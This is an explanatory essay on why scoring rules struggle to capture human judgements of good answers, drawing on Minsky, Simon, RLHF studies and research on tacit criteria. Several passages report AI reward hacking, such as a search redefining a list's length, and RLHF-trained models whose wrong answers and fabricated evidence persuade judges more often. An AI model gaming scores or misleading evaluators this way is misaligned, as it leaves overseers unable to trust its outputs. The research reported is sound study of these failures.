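# Why it is hard to write a loss function that captures a human sense of a good answer

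## What does a machine need before it can search for an answer?

A loss function is a formula that gives each output of a computer program a number, with lower numbers for better outputs. Engineers choose this formula before they train a machine-learning system, and training then adjusts the system to make the number as small as possible. The formula is easy to find for some jobs, such as forecasting tomorrow's temperature, where it can be the number of degrees between the forecast and the actual temperature. For other jobs, such as summarising an article, people can often tell a better output from a worse one but have no formula for measuring the difference.

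A computer *searches* for an answer by generating many candidates and keeping those that score best. To do this, it needs a *scoring rule*. Here the term means any formal procedure that turns a candidate answer into a number or a verdict of pass or fail, though statisticians use it more narrowly. A loss function is one kind of scoring rule.

### Generate and test

In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, which introduced the name "artificial intelligence", McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) called a problem well defined if a machine can test mechanically whether a proposed answer is valid. They wrote that one way to solve such a problem is to try all possible answers in order.

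A program can solve 3x + 4 = x + 10 without algebra by trying whole numbers in order, starting from zero. It stops at three, which makes both sides equal 13. This method, called generate-and-test, combines a generator that produces candidates with a test that accepts or rejects them. Neither part contains a method for solving equations.

McCarthy and his co-authors had already noted that the method is inefficient, and Minsky (1961) gave figures in *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence*. In one sense, he wrote, all well-defined problems are trivial, because a blind search through every possibility will eventually find any solution that exists. But searching every path through a game of checkers involves about 10<sup>40</sup> move choices, and chess about 10<sup>120</sup>. A computer made of every particle in the galaxy would still take impossibly long to search chess.

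Much of Minsky's article is therefore about better generators, and one of them matters for everything that follows. Suppose the test returns a graded score instead of a verdict. The program can then make a small change to each input, see which changes raise the score, move in that direction and repeat. Minsky called this hill-climbing. Its great virtue is that the effort of finding the right direction grows only in proportion to the number of inputs. It can get stuck on a minor peak. Minsky thought a different trouble more fundamental: on hard problems the score often forms a landscape of flat plateaus, where a small change makes no difference at all and the search wanders. (He also considered a device that only picks the better of two attempts, and noted that it does not define a goal.)

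A better generator shortens the search but does not improve the test, so if the test is faulty, the program finds a faulty answer sooner.

### Training as a search

Training a neural network is a search of the same kind, except that the candidates are settings of a program. A neural network is a long arithmetical formula containing many adjustable numbers, its parameters, which Zhang, Lipton and colleagues compare to knobs in *Dive into Deep Learning*. Their example is a device that must respond to the word "Alexa". The microphone collects roughly 44,000 measurements a second, and Zhang and colleagues admit that they could not write a rule to turn those measurements into a yes or a no, though they can recognise the word when they hear it. So people label many recordings, and a learning algorithm turns the knobs until the program's answers agree with the labels.

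Cotra, in *Supplement to "Why AI alignment could be hard"*, describes this as searching over computer programs instead of writing one. Each setting of the parameters is a different candidate program. Her simplest case is the template y = a × x + b, where a and b are the parameters. Here x might be the temperature and y the day's ice cream sales. Below are invented sales for three days, with the predictions from two settings of a and b.

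| Temperature | Actual sales | Setting A (a = 2, b = 5) | Setting B (a = 2.6, b = −4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25 | 25 | 22 |
| 20 | 45 | 45 | 48 |
| 30 | 71 | 65 | 74 |

The most common loss for predicting numbers is squared error, which squares each miss and adds up the results. Setting A is exactly right twice and misses by 6 once, so its loss is 0 + 0 + 36 = 36. Setting B misses by 3 every time, so its loss is 9 + 9 + 9 = 27, and a machine using this loss selects B because 27 is lower.

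If we add up the plain misses without squaring them, A scores 6 and B scores 9, so the loss selects A. The sales and the settings are the same as before, and only the loss has changed. Squaring punishes one large miss more than several small ones. Whether that is right depends on how much the seller minds running out on the hottest day, and that preference affects the result only if someone puts it into the formula.

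Real training tries far more than two settings, usually choosing them by gradient descent. This method calculates how a slight change in each parameter would alter the loss, then shifts every parameter in the direction that lowers it. From setting A, raising a from 2 to 2.01 lowers the squared error from 36 to 32.54, so the method raises a. The best possible setting here is a = 2.3 and b = 1, with a loss of 6. A direct calculation gives the answer for a template this simple, as Cotra points out, but the largest networks had hundreds of billions of parameters when she wrote in 2021.

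Gradient descent is hill-climbing in reverse, and it too can get stuck on plateaus. Someone who wants a program to sort photographs correctly would like to minimise the share it gets wrong. But a tiny change to one of the program's parameters usually changes none of its answers, so the share stays the same and gives no direction for improvement. Engineers therefore commonly minimise a smoother quantity, which Zhang and colleagues call a surrogate objective. Even in this textbook case, where everybody agrees what a mistake is, the formula that guides training measures what people want only indirectly.

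### Reward, metric, policy and proxy

A *reward function* is a scoring rule that training tries to make as large as possible. Reversing its sign turns it into a loss, and *Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2021) treats the two terms as roughly equivalent. "Reward" is the usual word in reinforcement learning, where a system makes attempts and training strengthens whatever led to high scores. The system being trained is called a *policy*, a rule for producing answers or actions. In noughts and crosses, a policy takes the moves so far and returns a legal next move, and the reward can be 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. A *metric* is a scoring rule that people use to measure and compare systems, whether or not training uses it. For example, the share of wrongly sorted photographs is a metric, while the smoother surrogate is the loss.

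A *proxy* is a measurable quantity that stands in for the quality people care about. Rudner and Toner give the example of a robot that has to move a mug. The designer wants the mug in its new place reasonably soon, with nothing broken, and writes an expression that encourages the robot to keep a certain distance from other objects and penalises it for being slow or putting the mug in the wrong spot. Rudner and Toner call what the designer wants the ideal specification, the expression the design specification, and what the robot then does the revealed specification. Another proxy, predicting the next word of a text, has turned out to be a powerful stand-in for giving a sensible reply, though they consider it far from perfect.

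How much a flaw in a proxy matters depends partly on *optimisation pressure*, which is how intensively a machine searches for a high score. Trying more candidates applies more pressure, so choosing between two ice cream formulas applies very little. Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

### Where the test comes with the problem

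A formal proof is valid if every step follows from the axioms or from earlier steps by a stated rule, and a program can check each step. The rules of chess define checkmate. In both cases the problem already includes the test. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists other fields where a program can supply the reward, including mathematics with checking software and computer code with unit tests, small programs that run the code and compare its results with the expected ones.

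Rudner and Toner mention summaries as a task for which a simple evaluation function is hard to specify. A program can count the words in a summary, measure how many of them also occur in the article, and check whether the names and dates match, but a summary could do well on all of these and leave out the main point. In current terminology, as *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) defines it, a task is verifiable if someone can measure correctness against a definitive truth, and non-verifiable if the criteria are subjective, as with creativity.

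For non-verifiable tasks, engineers use substitutes. One is a *reward model*, a network that learns from people's choices to predict which answer they would prefer. Another is a *rubric*, a list of weighted criteria for a single question, each of which an answer meets or fails. A *verifier* is the program or language model that applies a test or rubric to an answer.

*Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, by the AI researcher Jason Wei, lists five properties that make a task checkable: everyone agrees what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the result closely tracks the solution's real quality, and the check can rank solutions as well as accept them. A sudoku is slow to solve but trivial to check. But checking every statement in an essay can take longer than writing it, and anyone can propose a diet that would take years to evaluate. Wei's "law"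 is that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. His main evidence is that AI systems have solved most of the benchmarks people proposed. He adds that a benchmark without most of the five properties would struggle to become popular. This weakens his evidence, because popular benchmarks then mostly leave out the tasks that are hard to check.

### Simon on ill-structured problems

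Herbert Simon, who had helped write some of the earliest problem-solving programs, argued that there is no real border between well-structured and ill-structured problems, although the discussion so far suggests one. *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems* (Simon, 1973) begins with six features that people expect of a well-structured problem. The first is the Dartmouth condition, a definite criterion for testing a solution and a mechanical way to apply it. The next four require that the solver can represent every state it might consider, every move between states, all the knowledge it might acquire, and the effects of its actions on the outside world. The sixth is that all of this takes a practical amount of computation.

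Simon then showed that the standard examples of well-structured problems fail to meet these conditions. A proof checker meets the first condition, but a person looking for a proof may borrow an analogy from a different theorem, which was not part of the original problem. Chess fits even less well, because no program can compute the best move, although "best move" has an exact meaning in principle. The program instead maximises an approximate evaluation function, which is a proxy in the terms above, and the move with the highest value may be far from the one that wins. Simon thought it hardly an exaggeration to say that there are no well-structured problems, only ill-structured ones that somebody has formalised.

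Simon's main example of an ill-structured problem is an architect designing a house. The architect starts with no definite criterion for a good design and no list of possible designs, since he may yet think of a geodesic dome or walls made of ice. He begins by thinking of a floor plan and a structure. The structure reminds him of utilities, including a heating system that must hold 70 degrees when it is 5 below zero outside. Each small piece is well structured by the time he works on it, although the problem as a whole never is. Simon found the same pattern in an account of how the British navy designed a battleship, in which about fourteen departments introduced their requirements at different stages. He argued that a machine could also work this way, by alternating between ordinary problem-solving and retrieval from a large memory, and he saw no reason to think it would need a new kind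 of method.

This is a strong argument that a solver can start without a complete test, but a much weaker argument that anyone ends up with one. Simon conceded that the finished house may satisfy every requirement that comes to mind at the final inspection and still violate one that the architect had satisfied earlier and then forgotten. He also conceded that some proper criteria may never come to mind. A solver also needs a source of criteria. In Simon's account that source is the architect's memory, and he acknowledged that the programs of his day had no comparable store.

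Recent work with mathematicians supports his view that the border is vague. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, uses generate-and-test on a large scale. Language models propose changes to a program, and an evaluator scores each new version. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) notes that the user typically supplies the evaluator. In *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues (2026) followed 11 mathematicians who ran more than 2,300 AlphaEvolve experiments over three months. The participants worked out their scoring rules by trial and error, even though mathematics ought to be the easy case. One of them wanted a small set of hyperplanes (flat slices in many dimensions) that would together cut every edge of a figure. Counting the hyperplanes gave the search no direction. Partial credit for cutting most of the edges would provide one, but the participant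 objected that cutting 99% of them is very different from cutting 100%. A member of the team then suggested partial credit with a high penalty for every missed edge.

Other participants ran into *reward hacking*, in which a search raises the score without producing what the score was meant to measure. In one experiment, the system created a new type of list and redefined its length. The study is small, relies largely on interviews, and evaluates an interface the researchers built themselves, but the reports are specific and many are unflattering to the tool.

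These mathematicians could at least say what was wrong. A list with a false length breaks a definition and a missed edge is a specific error, so they could tell from each failure what to correct in the evaluator. A person who reads a poor summary may know only that it is poor. That informal judgement of one summary is not enough for the search, which needs a formal test that a program can apply to thousands of candidates without supervision.

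## Why is "I know a good answer when I see one" not enough?

When there is no written test for a good answer, a person can judge the answers instead. The machine proposes one answer after another until the person accepts one, so nobody has to write a formula. Clients have long worked with designers this way, and it goes well when the designer brings six sketches. A search produces far more than six answers, which is the most obvious difficulty but not the only one.

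### Too many answers to read

Suppose a search produces a million candidate answers and a person needs 30 seconds to judge each one. Judging them all would take about 8,300 hours, or a little over four years at 2,000 working hours a year.

Judging an answer longer than a paragraph probably takes more than thirty seconds. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback), Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave people three minutes to check one answer about a long story, and paid them $3 for a correct verdict and $1.50 for a wrong one. At that rate, a million verdicts would take one person 25 working years and cost between $1.5 million and $3 million.

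Training needs that many attempts. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, note that a system can take weeks of real time to learn an Atari video game, and that a person usually cannot give feedback on every step. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, quoted by Willison (2025), says that to practise a task, a machine must be able to start afresh and make many attempts, and something must reward each attempt.

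A company could hire a hundred judges and finish the million in about two weeks. It would have to hire them again for the next round of training, because a changed system produces new answers. The judges would also apply different standards. In Wen's experiment, different judges' verdicts on the same programs correlated at only 0.63, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relation. Even a single judge may be inconsistent, since people often change their criteria as they grade.

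### A verdict without a direction

A person who answers only yes or no can't guide a search before the first yes, because a no doesn't show how close the attempt was. For example, a lock with four dials, each numbered 0 to 9, has 10,000 possible codes. If the only feedback is whether the lock opens, a machine has to try the codes one by one, which takes about 5,000 attempts on average.

Now suppose someone compares two codes for a lock and picks the one with more correct digits, or declares a tie. That person is acting as what Minsky called a comparator, a device that picks the better of two attempts. If its choices are transitive (whenever A beats B and B beats C, A also beats C), the comparator at least defines progress, and we can give the machine a time limit and ask it to do its best. But the comparator still sets no goal, because picking the better of two codes doesn't show whether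 either one opens the lock.

Minsky added that a comparator alone, "however shrewd", does not improve on exhaustive search. If the machine tries whole codes in random order and keeps the winner of each comparison, it reaches the right code no sooner than it would without comparing. It gains only when it changes one dial at a time. A win then shows that the new digit is right, a loss shows that the old digit was right, and a tie rules out both. Each dial takes at most eight comparisons, so the whole lock takes at most 32. The faster search depends on knowing which codes are neighbours as well as on the comparisons. Minsky called this kind of link between similar attempts a heuristic connection.

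An essay has no fixed set of qualities that can be adjusted one at a time. Two good essays on the same subject may not share a sentence, and a change that improves the opening can spoil the argument three pages later. A reader's preference for the second draft does not show whether the reason was the examples, the tone or the length.

Researchers call part of this the credit assignment problem, which means working out which of many earlier actions caused a result, such as which moves won a game of Go. Leike and colleagues see an advantage in judging outcomes because the person does not have to solve this problem. The training algorithm can solve it by relating many attempts to their scores, but this requires a great many scores, and human verdicts were already scarce. Engineers can get more scores from a reward model, which imitates the judge, but the algorithm then searches for answers that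 score well with the imitation rather than with the judge.

Adding judges can also destroy the transitivity that Minsky's argument requires. Suppose one judge ranks three drafts A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Each judge is consistent, but a machine that follows the majority would move from C to B to A and back to C.

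### Answers unlike the ones the judge learned on

Even if detailed verdicts took no effort to give, they would come from someone who learned to judge from ordinary answers. A teacher who has marked a thousand essays may come to trust correct terminology as a sign of understanding. This sign is fairly reliable among students, because few of them master the terms without learning the subject. But a search that keeps whatever the teacher approves of can find answers that use the right terms without any understanding behind them.

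The teacher's experience can also lead them to reject a good answer. Leike and colleagues give the example of Move 37, played by the Go program AlphaGo. No human would have recommended the move, but it turned the game in AlphaGo's favour. A judge approving moves one by one might well have rejected it. Leike and colleagues contrast the move with solutions that exploit a bug in a simulator, which are equally unexpected but worthless. To someone who has seen neither before, a brilliant answer and a cheat can look equally odd. Some cheats even look normal, like the robot hand that appeared from the camera's position to be grasping a ball but wasn't.

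Wen and colleagues observed something similar when students with Python experience judged computer programs. In a pilot study, the students typically wrote a few simple tests for each program, 2.4 on average, and avoided complicated inputs. They also looked early for common mistakes, such as reading past the end of a list. These are sensible habits, and wrong programs from the model before RLHF typically failed the first test a judge wrote.

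The researchers then trained the model to pass the two simplest tests for each problem, as a stand-in for the students' approval. Afterwards, some of its wrong programs passed every test the judges wrote. Its wrong programs also had fewer of the familiar mistakes and a structure that was harder to follow, so the judges relied even more on their tests.

### Answers beyond the judge

A student who doubts that a program works can at least run it. Andreas Stuhlmüller, founder of the research organisation Ought, gave a talk about questions whose answers can't be checked this way. In his example, someone who wears glasses wonders whether to have laser eye surgery. One expert says no, because the risk of complications outweighs the benefits. Another says yes, because over ten years the surgery will pay for itself and save time. A person without medical knowledge can't tell which answer is better.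 Stuhlmüller also assumes that the experts, human or machine, care only about the score this person gives them.

Judging an answer by its results does not help much. Stuhlmüller points out that some results take ten years or longer to appear, and even then people may disagree about whether they were good. Checking the reasoning is no easier, since people ask an expert because the expert knows more than they do.

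His reply is *factored evaluation*, splitting a question until the pieces are small enough for the person to judge. Someone who cannot assess eye surgery can still read ten Reddit posts and tell which of two lists gives the factors the posts discuss. The person then uses the answers to small questions to help judge a slightly larger one, and so on up to the original.

Ought tried this with artificial experts, who had read a long article that the judge had not. In Stuhlmüller's demonstration, the article is about Project Habakkuk, a British plan from the Second World War to build an aircraft carrier out of wood pulp and ice. One answer is that the plan had fundamental problems and would not have worked. The other is that it could have worked if military commanders had not opposed it. Both sound plausible, so the judge asks for the best argument and learns that the television programme *MythBusters*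 built a boat from the same material. The judge then asks whether anything defeats that argument. The chain ends with two quotations from the article, one of which records that the programme's makers doubted the material would work for an aircraft carrier. The judge can see, without having read the rest of the article, that this quotation settles the point.

One expert was told to be honest and the other to trick the judge. When a listener asked whether the honest expert earned a reward, Stuhlmüller said that Ought was relying on participants to do the right thing for the time being. The demonstration therefore shows how the procedure works, but it does not test whether the scores alone would make an expert honest.

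Ought (2020) then measured how often the method gets the right answer, using film reviews by Roger Ebert. An expert read a review and made a claim about it that was very likely true or very likely false. The expert supported the claim with smaller claims and quotations, and a second expert added quotations against it. Several judges rated each step without seeing the other steps, and the method accepted a claim only if every step passed.

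Judges who saw only the claim did no better than chance. With two layers of argument, 91% of the claims the method accepted were true, though it accepted only 42% of the true ones. It classified 69% of the 49 claims correctly, compared with the 51% it would have scored by calling every claim false. The team chose the settings behind these figures after seeing the data. Under another setting, only 60% of the accepted claims were true and the method classified 59% correctly. Ought called the method brittle, mainly because judges disagreed so much about the same step.

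Under one setting, the method accepted nine false claims, and in eight of those cases the judges had overlooked that a piece of evidence was missing. One claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The supporting claims established that the reviewer emphasised the politics and was excited that the film was spreading, but not that the politics was the reason for the excitement. The reviewer actually cared about the film's artistic treatment of history. The opposing expert could reply only with quotations from the review, and none could show that this evidence was missing.

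### When training rewards approval

The dishonest expert in Ought's experiments was instructed to mislead, but a search can drift towards misleading answers without such instructions if those answers win more approval. Wen and colleagues set out to measure this under RLHF, in which developers collect people's verdicts on a system's answers, train a reward model on those verdicts, and then train the system to get high scores from that model.

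They used two small language models and compared each before and after this training. One model answered questions about stories roughly 5,000 tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word) by choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. Thirty-five judges, many of them teachers, writers or editors, could consult the story and had three minutes to decide. The other model wrote the programs described above, and ten students had ten minutes to check each one. The researchers already had the correct verdicts, from readers without a time limit and from full sets of tests.

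For the stories, they tried two reward models. One was trained on people's judgments of similar answers and arguments, and the other on general votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors choose between two systems' replies.

| Task and training signal | Share of all verdicts that were wrong, before and after | Share of wrong answers that judges accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, specific reward model | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
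| Stories, general reward model | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

After the models were trained, judges approved between 6 and 14 percentage points more of their answers, but the share of correct answers barely rose. In the worst case, the judges were wrong more than half the time, which is worse than random guessing. They were still trying, since they used the full three minutes on the stories both before and after training, and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model. The story model invented evidence both before and after training, but afterward its inventions were more convincing and its arguments contradicted themselves less often.

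Wen and colleagues presented this as a consequence of standard practice, but that claim now looks doubtful. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) found that the code cut each story to a few hundred tokens before passing it to the model. They used a language model to compare the cut and uncut versions, and it classified 86 to 88% of the examples as no longer containing enough information to answer the question. The reward models received no story at all. Training therefore had almost no way to favor correct answers over ones that only sounded right.

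Chandna and colleagues reran the version with the general reward model, but restored the full stories, switched to a newer language model and let it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original run it had fallen from about 52% to about 50%.

Their correction also has gaps. When they put the cuts back but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance and the original decline did not return, so the cuts cannot fully explain that decline. They did not repeat the study with human judges or rerun the programming task. They did notice that the experiment's code limited each program to 384 tokens, which may have pushed the model towards dense, unreadable code.

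The forum version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, includes a reply from the original team. They point out that popular training software commonly cuts long inputs, and that a reward model without the story imitates people who have no time to check a long article. This is a fair defence of the experiment as a study of hurried supervision, but a weaker one of the word "standard", particularly since, according to Chandna and colleagues, the original paper mentions neither the cuts nor the missing stories.

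The measurements of the judges are still valid. People with the whole story in front of them accepted more wrong answers after training had favoured persuasive answers. But the experiment does not show how often this happens when the training signal has access to the facts.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports a similar pattern with a different measure. Evaluators gave the top rating to more than 80% of a model's responses after RLHF, an increase of 48% over the untrained baseline. In the Marketplace benchmark, the model also used more empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering (misleading people with true statements). But this is a count of misleading language, and readers may not always be misled by it.

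### Is judging easier than producing?

Letting a person judge makes sense only if judging is easier than doing the work. Leike and colleagues explicitly assumed that, for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour.

The idea that an answer can be easier to check than to find has formal support in the theory of computation. Suppose we want a round trip through a network that visits every point exactly once. With known methods, finding one can take a computer an enormous amount of time, but anyone can check a proposed trip by following it. Computer scientists widely believe that many problems are much harder to solve than to check. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives an everyday example. A team of engineers takes years to write a site like Instagram, but a user can quickly see whether it works.

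The advantage disappears if we ask for the shortest round trip, because following a proposed route shows how long it is but not whether a shorter one exists. No one knows a quick general method for confirming that none does. Much of what people want from an answer is hard to confirm for the same reason. A summary should leave out nothing important, and a program should have no security holes. To confirm either, a judge has to establish that something is absent, which is where Ought's judges went wrong.

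Leike and colleagues acknowledged an exception for bare yes-or-no answers, which take as much work to check as to produce. They argued that checking becomes easier again once the person also asks for an explanation, because an explanation is typically easier to evaluate than to produce. Wen's story task comes close to testing this, since the model chose between two answers and argued for its choice. Judges were wrong more than 40% of the time even before any RLHF. They had only three minutes, which is very little for a story of that length, while the readers who settled the correct answers had unlimited time. The result therefore does not refute the assumption for judges with more time, but an explanation evidently helps a judge little when there is no time to check it.

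People also cannot evaluate some outcomes unaided, as Leike and colleagues accepted. Some are too technical, such as machine code, and others have delayed effects, such as releasing a new gene into an ecosystem. They proposed *recursive reward modelling*, which trains simpler systems to help a person judge more complex ones. They left open whether the simpler systems' mistakes would add up from one level to the next.

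Leike later put the general claim more strongly in his post *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, which calls it a very general principle and applies it to research on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. Counterexamples came up during his talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*. Encrypting a message is much easier than breaking the encryption, and signing your name is easier than deciding whether a scribble is your signature. An audience member pointed out that digital signatures work the other way round, since anyone can verify one but only the holder of the secret key can easily make one. Leike maintained that the claim holds for academic research.

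*Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment* makes the more cautious claim that some parts of alignment research seem easier to evaluate than others. This fits the evidence better than a general principle. Judging is easier when a good answer comes with its own proof and the judge has time to follow it. The judge may have no advantage when quality depends on what an answer omits or what happens years later.

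Splitting the judgement into parts helps only if the person can name the parts. Leike and colleagues warn that if the person neglects one aspect of a task, the trained system may push that aspect in any direction. Their example is a system that writes fantasy novels, with helpers that summarise the plot, check the grammar, describe how the characters develop and assess the flow of the prose. A reader could find nothing wrong with any of these aspects, still think the book was dull, and be unable to say which aspect was missing from the list.

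## Why can people not write down the standard they judge by?

A reader who finds a novel dull but can't say what is missing may have a standard that she applies reliably but can't put into words. She may instead still be working out her standard as she reads. Or there may be no single standard to write down, because another reader would judge the novel differently, and so might she next month. This matters for building a scoring rule, because a method for recovering an unspoken standard is little use if the standard is unfinished or the judges want different things.

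### Standards people hold but cannot state

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi argued in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that people know more than they can tell. Someone can pick a friend's face out of a thousand without being able to explain how. Philosophers call this tacit knowledge. Polanyi also discussed a kit of pictures that the police had begun to use, from which a witness assembles a likeness by choosing a nose, a mouth and other features. He granted that the kit communicates much of what the witness knows, but the witness still can't explain how they match a remembered nose to a printed one.

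Polanyi argued that people are often unable to give reasons. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson went further, arguing that the reasons people do give are often wrong, because people have little access to the processes behind their judgements and fill the gap with plausible guesses. In one of their experiments, shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row. They preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when the interviewer asked about it, nearly everyone denied that it had mattered.

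The shoppers may have been less mistaken than they seem. Suppose a shopper works from left to right and switches to the next pair whenever it seems at least as good as the one before. She will end up with the rightmost pair because of its position, even though she never considered position when comparing the pairs.

A later experiment comes closer to what happens when someone tries to write down a standard. Wilson and Schooler (1991), in *Thinking too much*, had 49 college students taste five strawberry jams and compared their ratings with those of experts. Before rating the jams, half the students wrote down why they liked or disliked each one, while the other half wrote about why they had chosen their university subject. Mende-Siedlecki and Van Bavel describe a version of the procedure in which the experimenter throws away what the students wrote. A second experimenter, who doesn't know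 which group a student belongs to, then collects anonymous ratings from 1 to 9.

Jam ratings by students who had written about their university subject correlated with the experts' ratings at 0.55. For students who had explained their taste in jam, the correlation was 0.11, which is close to zero. Wilson and Schooler argued that analysing reasons draws people's attention to poor criteria, which they then use. A student may write about a jam's chunkiness because it is easy to describe, and then rate the jams on chunkiness.

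In a second study, 243 students chose college courses. Some analysed their reasons, and others rated every attribute of every course, which is close to filling in a rubric. Both groups' choices agreed less with expert opinion than those of students who did neither. Wilson and Schooler thought that rating many attributes worsened choices in a different way from analysing reasons, by making the courses look more alike.

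The psychologists Ben Newell and David Shanks, who doubt that unconscious processes play much part in decisions, re-examined the jam study in The MIT Press Reader's *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making*. They point out that the students' ratings closely followed their written reasons, so the students knew what they were basing their ratings on, even if the experts would have used a different basis. Most of the students also tasted all five jams before writing anything, so they were writing from memory. In an early version of the study, five students wrote their reasons straight after tasting each jam and agreed more closely with the experts, but five people are too few to support a firm conclusion.

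It is also unclear why students should like the same jams as experts. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) avoided this problem by using participants' own later opinions as the standard. People evaluated two types of poster and chose one to take home. Those who had analysed the reasons for their preferences tended to choose a different type from those who had not, and three weeks later they were less satisfied with their choice.

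It is uncertain whether these results would replicate, because attempts to repeat related findings have had mixed results. Schooler had earlier found that people who wrote a description of a robber then picked him out of a line-up about 25% less often than people who did an unrelated writing task. Later studies found a smaller effect. The Dutch psychologist Ap Dijksterhuis and his colleagues went further, reporting that 60% of people chose the best of four cars after solving anagrams, compared with 25% of those who had spent the time thinking about the choice. Many researchers, including Newell and Shanks, could not reproduce this, and an experiment with almost 400 participants found no advantage for the distracted group. That failure doesn't refute the jam study, which tested the effect of stating reasons rather than the benefits of not thinking, but it is a reason to put limited weight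 on a study of 49 students.

The best evidence that people do know their own standards comes from Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*. They ran five studies with 1,144 Americans. In the main task, each person made 100 choices between two rental homes, or two films, that differed in nine attributes (for homes, these included size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic). Participants then reported how much weight they had given each attribute, and the researchers compared these reports with the weights that best explained their choices.

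The average correlation was 0.80 and 0.86 in the two studies of homes, and 0.57 for films. About half the people choosing homes relied on a single attribute, which is easy to report, but excluding them lowered the correlations only to 0.75 and 0.82. Morris and colleagues also showed outside observers the choices people made and paid the observers for guessing the weights accurately. The observers did worse than the choosers, so the choosers were probably not just inferring their reasons from their own behaviour. The researchers also found a fault in tests from the 1970s and 1980s, which assumed that everyone weighs all the attributes and adds them up. Only 40% of the participants in the new studies did so.

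These results are hard to reconcile with the claim that people are mostly guessing about themselves. But Morris's participants were given the nine attributes, much as Polanyi's witness was given a kit of noses and mouths, and only had to report how much each one counted. They were also given a value for each attribute. For the films, the scores for plot and dialogue came from a database of user ratings. Someone writing a standard for good essays must think of the attributes and find a way to measure them before the weights matter.

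If people apply a standard consistently but cannot state it, they can demonstrate it by judging examples, and a program can search for a rule that reproduces their judgements. The "Alexa" detector learned this way from labelled recordings. But many different rules fit any set of examples. When a teacher rejects a comment on a student's program, for instance, the rejection does not show whether the comment was wrong, was too long or gave away too much of the answer.

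Tang, Abulikemu and colleagues (2026), in *ValiAssist*, tried to learn more from each example by having teachers rewrite a faulty comment. Their system uses the two versions and the student's code to propose a general rule of the form "when the code has this feature, change the comment in that way", which the teacher can then correct. In a test with 16 instructors, the resulting comments satisfied 91% of the instructors' own criteria, compared with 57% for a baseline system that used criteria in ordinary language. These percentages count only the criteria that the instructors managed to express, so they miss anything else an instructor might care about.

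### Standards that form during the judging

In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) observed people whose verdicts were inconsistent. A person with a tacit standard should give consistent verdicts, even if they describe their reasons badly. The researchers gave a tool called EvalGen to nine practitioners who had built products with language models. The user marks a model's answers good or bad, and the tool looks for automatic checks that agree with those marks.

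Shankar and colleagues had practitioners grade a language model's answers for a set of 100 tweets. For each tweet, the model had to name up to three well-known people or things, describe each in a sentence, and not list hashtags. The practitioners worked for up to 40 minutes and thought aloud. Many sounded unsure of their grades, saying "I guess" as they clicked. Afterwards, they rated whether the automatic checks matched their grades, giving scores from 1 to 6 on a seven-point scale. The researchers mainly attributed the low ratings to people's uncertainty about their own criteria.

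They called this pattern *criteria drift*. Five of the nine participants wanted to add a criterion when they saw a new kind of bad answer, and five changed the meaning of a criterion they already had. For example, two participants began with the rule that every name in an answer must be a proper noun. After seeing how many answers mixed proper nouns with other names, both wanted to require only that most of the names be proper nouns. One participant twice marked an answer bad without thinking it was bad, to stay consistent with earlier grades.

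The participants needed criteria to grade answers, but they could only find out what their criteria were by grading. Two of them graded some answers before choosing any criteria, and both found this useful. One discovered rules that were missing from the instructions to the model. But grading some answers first was not enough to settle the criteria. People kept revising them as they graded more answers, and some went back to change their earlier grades.

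A list of suggestions helped here too. Eight of the nine people were pleasantly surprised that EvalGen's proposed criteria reflected what they wanted, and one said the suggestions relieved writer's block. They evidently had standards they could recognise but had not put into words, as Polanyi would expect.

Adding a criterion is also consistent with having held a tacit standard all along. Simon's architect wanted a warm house from the start, but he thinks of the heating only when a floor plan reminds him. A tacit standard doesn't explain as well why participants changed "all proper nouns" to "mostly proper nouns". They meant the strict version when they applied it, and they relaxed it after seeing the model's output.

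Shankar and colleagues concluded that people cannot completely determine their criteria before judging any answers. That is a strong conclusion to draw from nine people, most of whom were grading a task that somebody else had chosen. A practitioner whose own product depended on the answers might have started with firmer rules. The researchers doubted that the criteria would settle after another hour or two, because people were adapting them to the answers and new answers keep coming. They compared this with teachers, who often revise a marking scheme as common errors appear, and with courts. In a 1964 obscenity case, a Supreme Court justice said that he knew such material when he saw it. Shankar and colleagues cite the legal scholar Paul Gewirtz, who defends judges who give the best answer they can for now and keep thinking. These comparisons make it plausible that the criteria never settle,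 but nobody in the study graded for long enough to test this.

In *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026) studied whether revising criteria improves or spoils them. The participants were five dietitians, five mathematics teachers and ten lay people who had used a dietitian or tutor. Each person wrote criteria for three tasks, such as advising someone with Crohn's disease or giving a hint to a student stuck on an equation. They spent about ten minutes writing criteria from the task alone, then read three answers from different language models and spent about fifteen minutes adding to or revising the criteria. Five language models went through the same two stages.

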